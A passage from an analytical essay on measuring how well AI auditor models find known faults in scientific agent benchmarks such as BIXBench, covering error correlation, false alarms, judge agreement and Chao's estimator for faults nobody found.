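The auditors missed the same issues more often than they would have if their errors were independent. If we scattered each auditor's matches at random over the 24 issues, four or more issues would remain unmatched in only 1.6% of cases. The counts imply an average error correlation between 0.20 and 0.25, lower than the 0.39 among Kohli's nine judges. Three independent auditors with the average score would match about 20 issues, roughly as many as these five matched together. As with the judges, the overlap may arise because some issues are harder to find than others.

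Adding an auditor can never lower a union's score, because the score doesn't penalize false alarms. This union produced 383 findings for someone to read, almost six times as many as Opus alone. Counting only issues that at least two auditors matched leaves 15, and requiring at least three leaves 11.

Five different models may also not be necessary. Tu and colleagues tried a version of their method in two coding agents, which can inspect a benchmark's files. The version in OpenAI's Codex matched 20 BIXBench issues on its own, as many as the five models combined, while the version in Anthropic's Claude Code matched 14. On ScienceAgentBench, Claude Code matched more issues than Codex, 10 of 12 compared with 7.

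### Findings outside the list

Of the 383 findings, 111 at least partly matched a known issue and 272 did not. An unmatched finding may be a false alarm or a real fault that nobody had recorded. In one task, for example, the reference program drops two samples without notifying the agent. All five auditors reported this, but it does not appear in the experts' revisions.

Some gaps in the list are deliberate. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) explains that the reviewers tried not to overcorrect, and left some questions alone because a competent expert could fill in the missing details. An auditor that correctly points out one of these missing details gets no credit.

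A list of faults can also be incomplete when researchers plant the faults themselves. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted rule violations into records of an agent's work. In some cases the insertion also left an unrecorded edit, which was a second real fault. Auditors were penalised for reporting it until the researchers corrected the answer key and rescored the stored answers.

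A long report is hard to interpret when the list of issues is incomplete. Ranking the auditors by exact or partial matches gives almost the same order as ranking them by number of findings. Flash has the most of both, and it matched nine more issues than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference with an exact p-value between 0.004 and 0.012. But Flash made about 2.5 findings per revised task and Pro made one. If each finding had a 10% chance of matching a given issue by luck, Flash would get 5.5 lucky matches on average and Pro 2.4. AuditBench has the same guessing problem, but here the number of guesses also varies between auditors.

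The experts revised 17 of the 50 tasks (34%), so an auditor that could not tell those tasks from the rest would have about 34% of its findings in them. The share was 37% for Flash, 47% for Opus and 52% for Sonnet. Sonnet concentrated most on the revised tasks, even though it matched the fewest issues exactly. This comparison doesn't need a judge to match findings to issues, but it still treats the other 33 tasks as if they were sound.

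### Checking unmatched findings and the judge

Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 unmatched findings into five groups:

- 112 complained about the scoring without showing that it would harm a valid answer.
- 48 disputed scientific choices that were defensible.
- 44 asked for information that the test environment already supplied.
- 44 were valid requests for clarification that would not affect the score.
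- 24 pointed to a concrete contradiction that could change the answer.

Merging duplicates reduced the last group to five possible faults, including the two dropped samples. Tu and colleagues checked these by hand but do not call them confirmed. Sorting all the findings took less than an hour, about 13 seconds each on average, so some of the dismissed findings may deserve another look.

Wang and colleagues instead reviewed a sample of their auditor's findings, whether or not the findings were on a list of known issues. They fully agreed with 73% (Wilson interval 60% to 83%) of 56 findings that the auditor had called major, drawn from 12 benchmarks. They agreed with 92% of a separate sample of 25 findings from SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor could also read records of agents' attempts.

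The number of matches also depends on the judge. When GPT-5.4 and Sonnet judged the same 247 pairs of findings and issues as Flash, any two judges agreed on 79% to 88% of them. The union had 20 exact matches according to Flash, 19 according to GPT-5.4 and 17 according to Sonnet. This three-issue range is larger than Opus's lead of one issue over GPT-5.4. With partial matches included, the totals were 23, 24 and 23. Tu and colleagues also checked every exact match behind their main result and found no mistakes, but that check can't reveal matches that Flash missed.

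### Counts for a fair comparison

A fair comparison needs the number of distinct findings each auditor reported, and the number that reviewers confirmed, refuted or left undecided. Suppose auditor A reports 100 findings, of which reviewers confirm 40, refute 20 and can't decide on 40. Auditor B reports 40, with 24 confirmed, 12 refuted and 4 undecided. A has found more faults, but the share of its findings that are real could be from 40% to 80%, compared with 60% to 70% for B. A single precision figure would leave out this uncertainty, which comes from the undecided findings.

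*Veritas* (2026) describes an audit that separates reported faults from confirmed ones. Its AI auditor produced 723 findings on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. A second agent tried to refute each finding, for instance by showing that the auditor had misread the code or that another check would catch the problem. Where possible, the researchers then tested the surviving findings by running solutions through the real scoring program. The audit as a whole confirmed that 27 of the 82 tasks accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one.

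To compare several auditors, researchers could pool all their findings, remove the auditors' names and have experts judge each distinct finding once. Every auditor would then get credit for real faults that were on nobody's list. Faults that all of them missed would still be absent, but the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many there are. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number missed as

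f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₁ is the number of faults that exactly one auditor found and f₂ the number that exactly two found. For the BIXBench issues this gives 5²/(2 × 4), or about 3, close to the four that the auditors actually missed. The estimate tends to be too low when auditors share blind spots, because a fault that is hard for all of them leaves no trace in either count.
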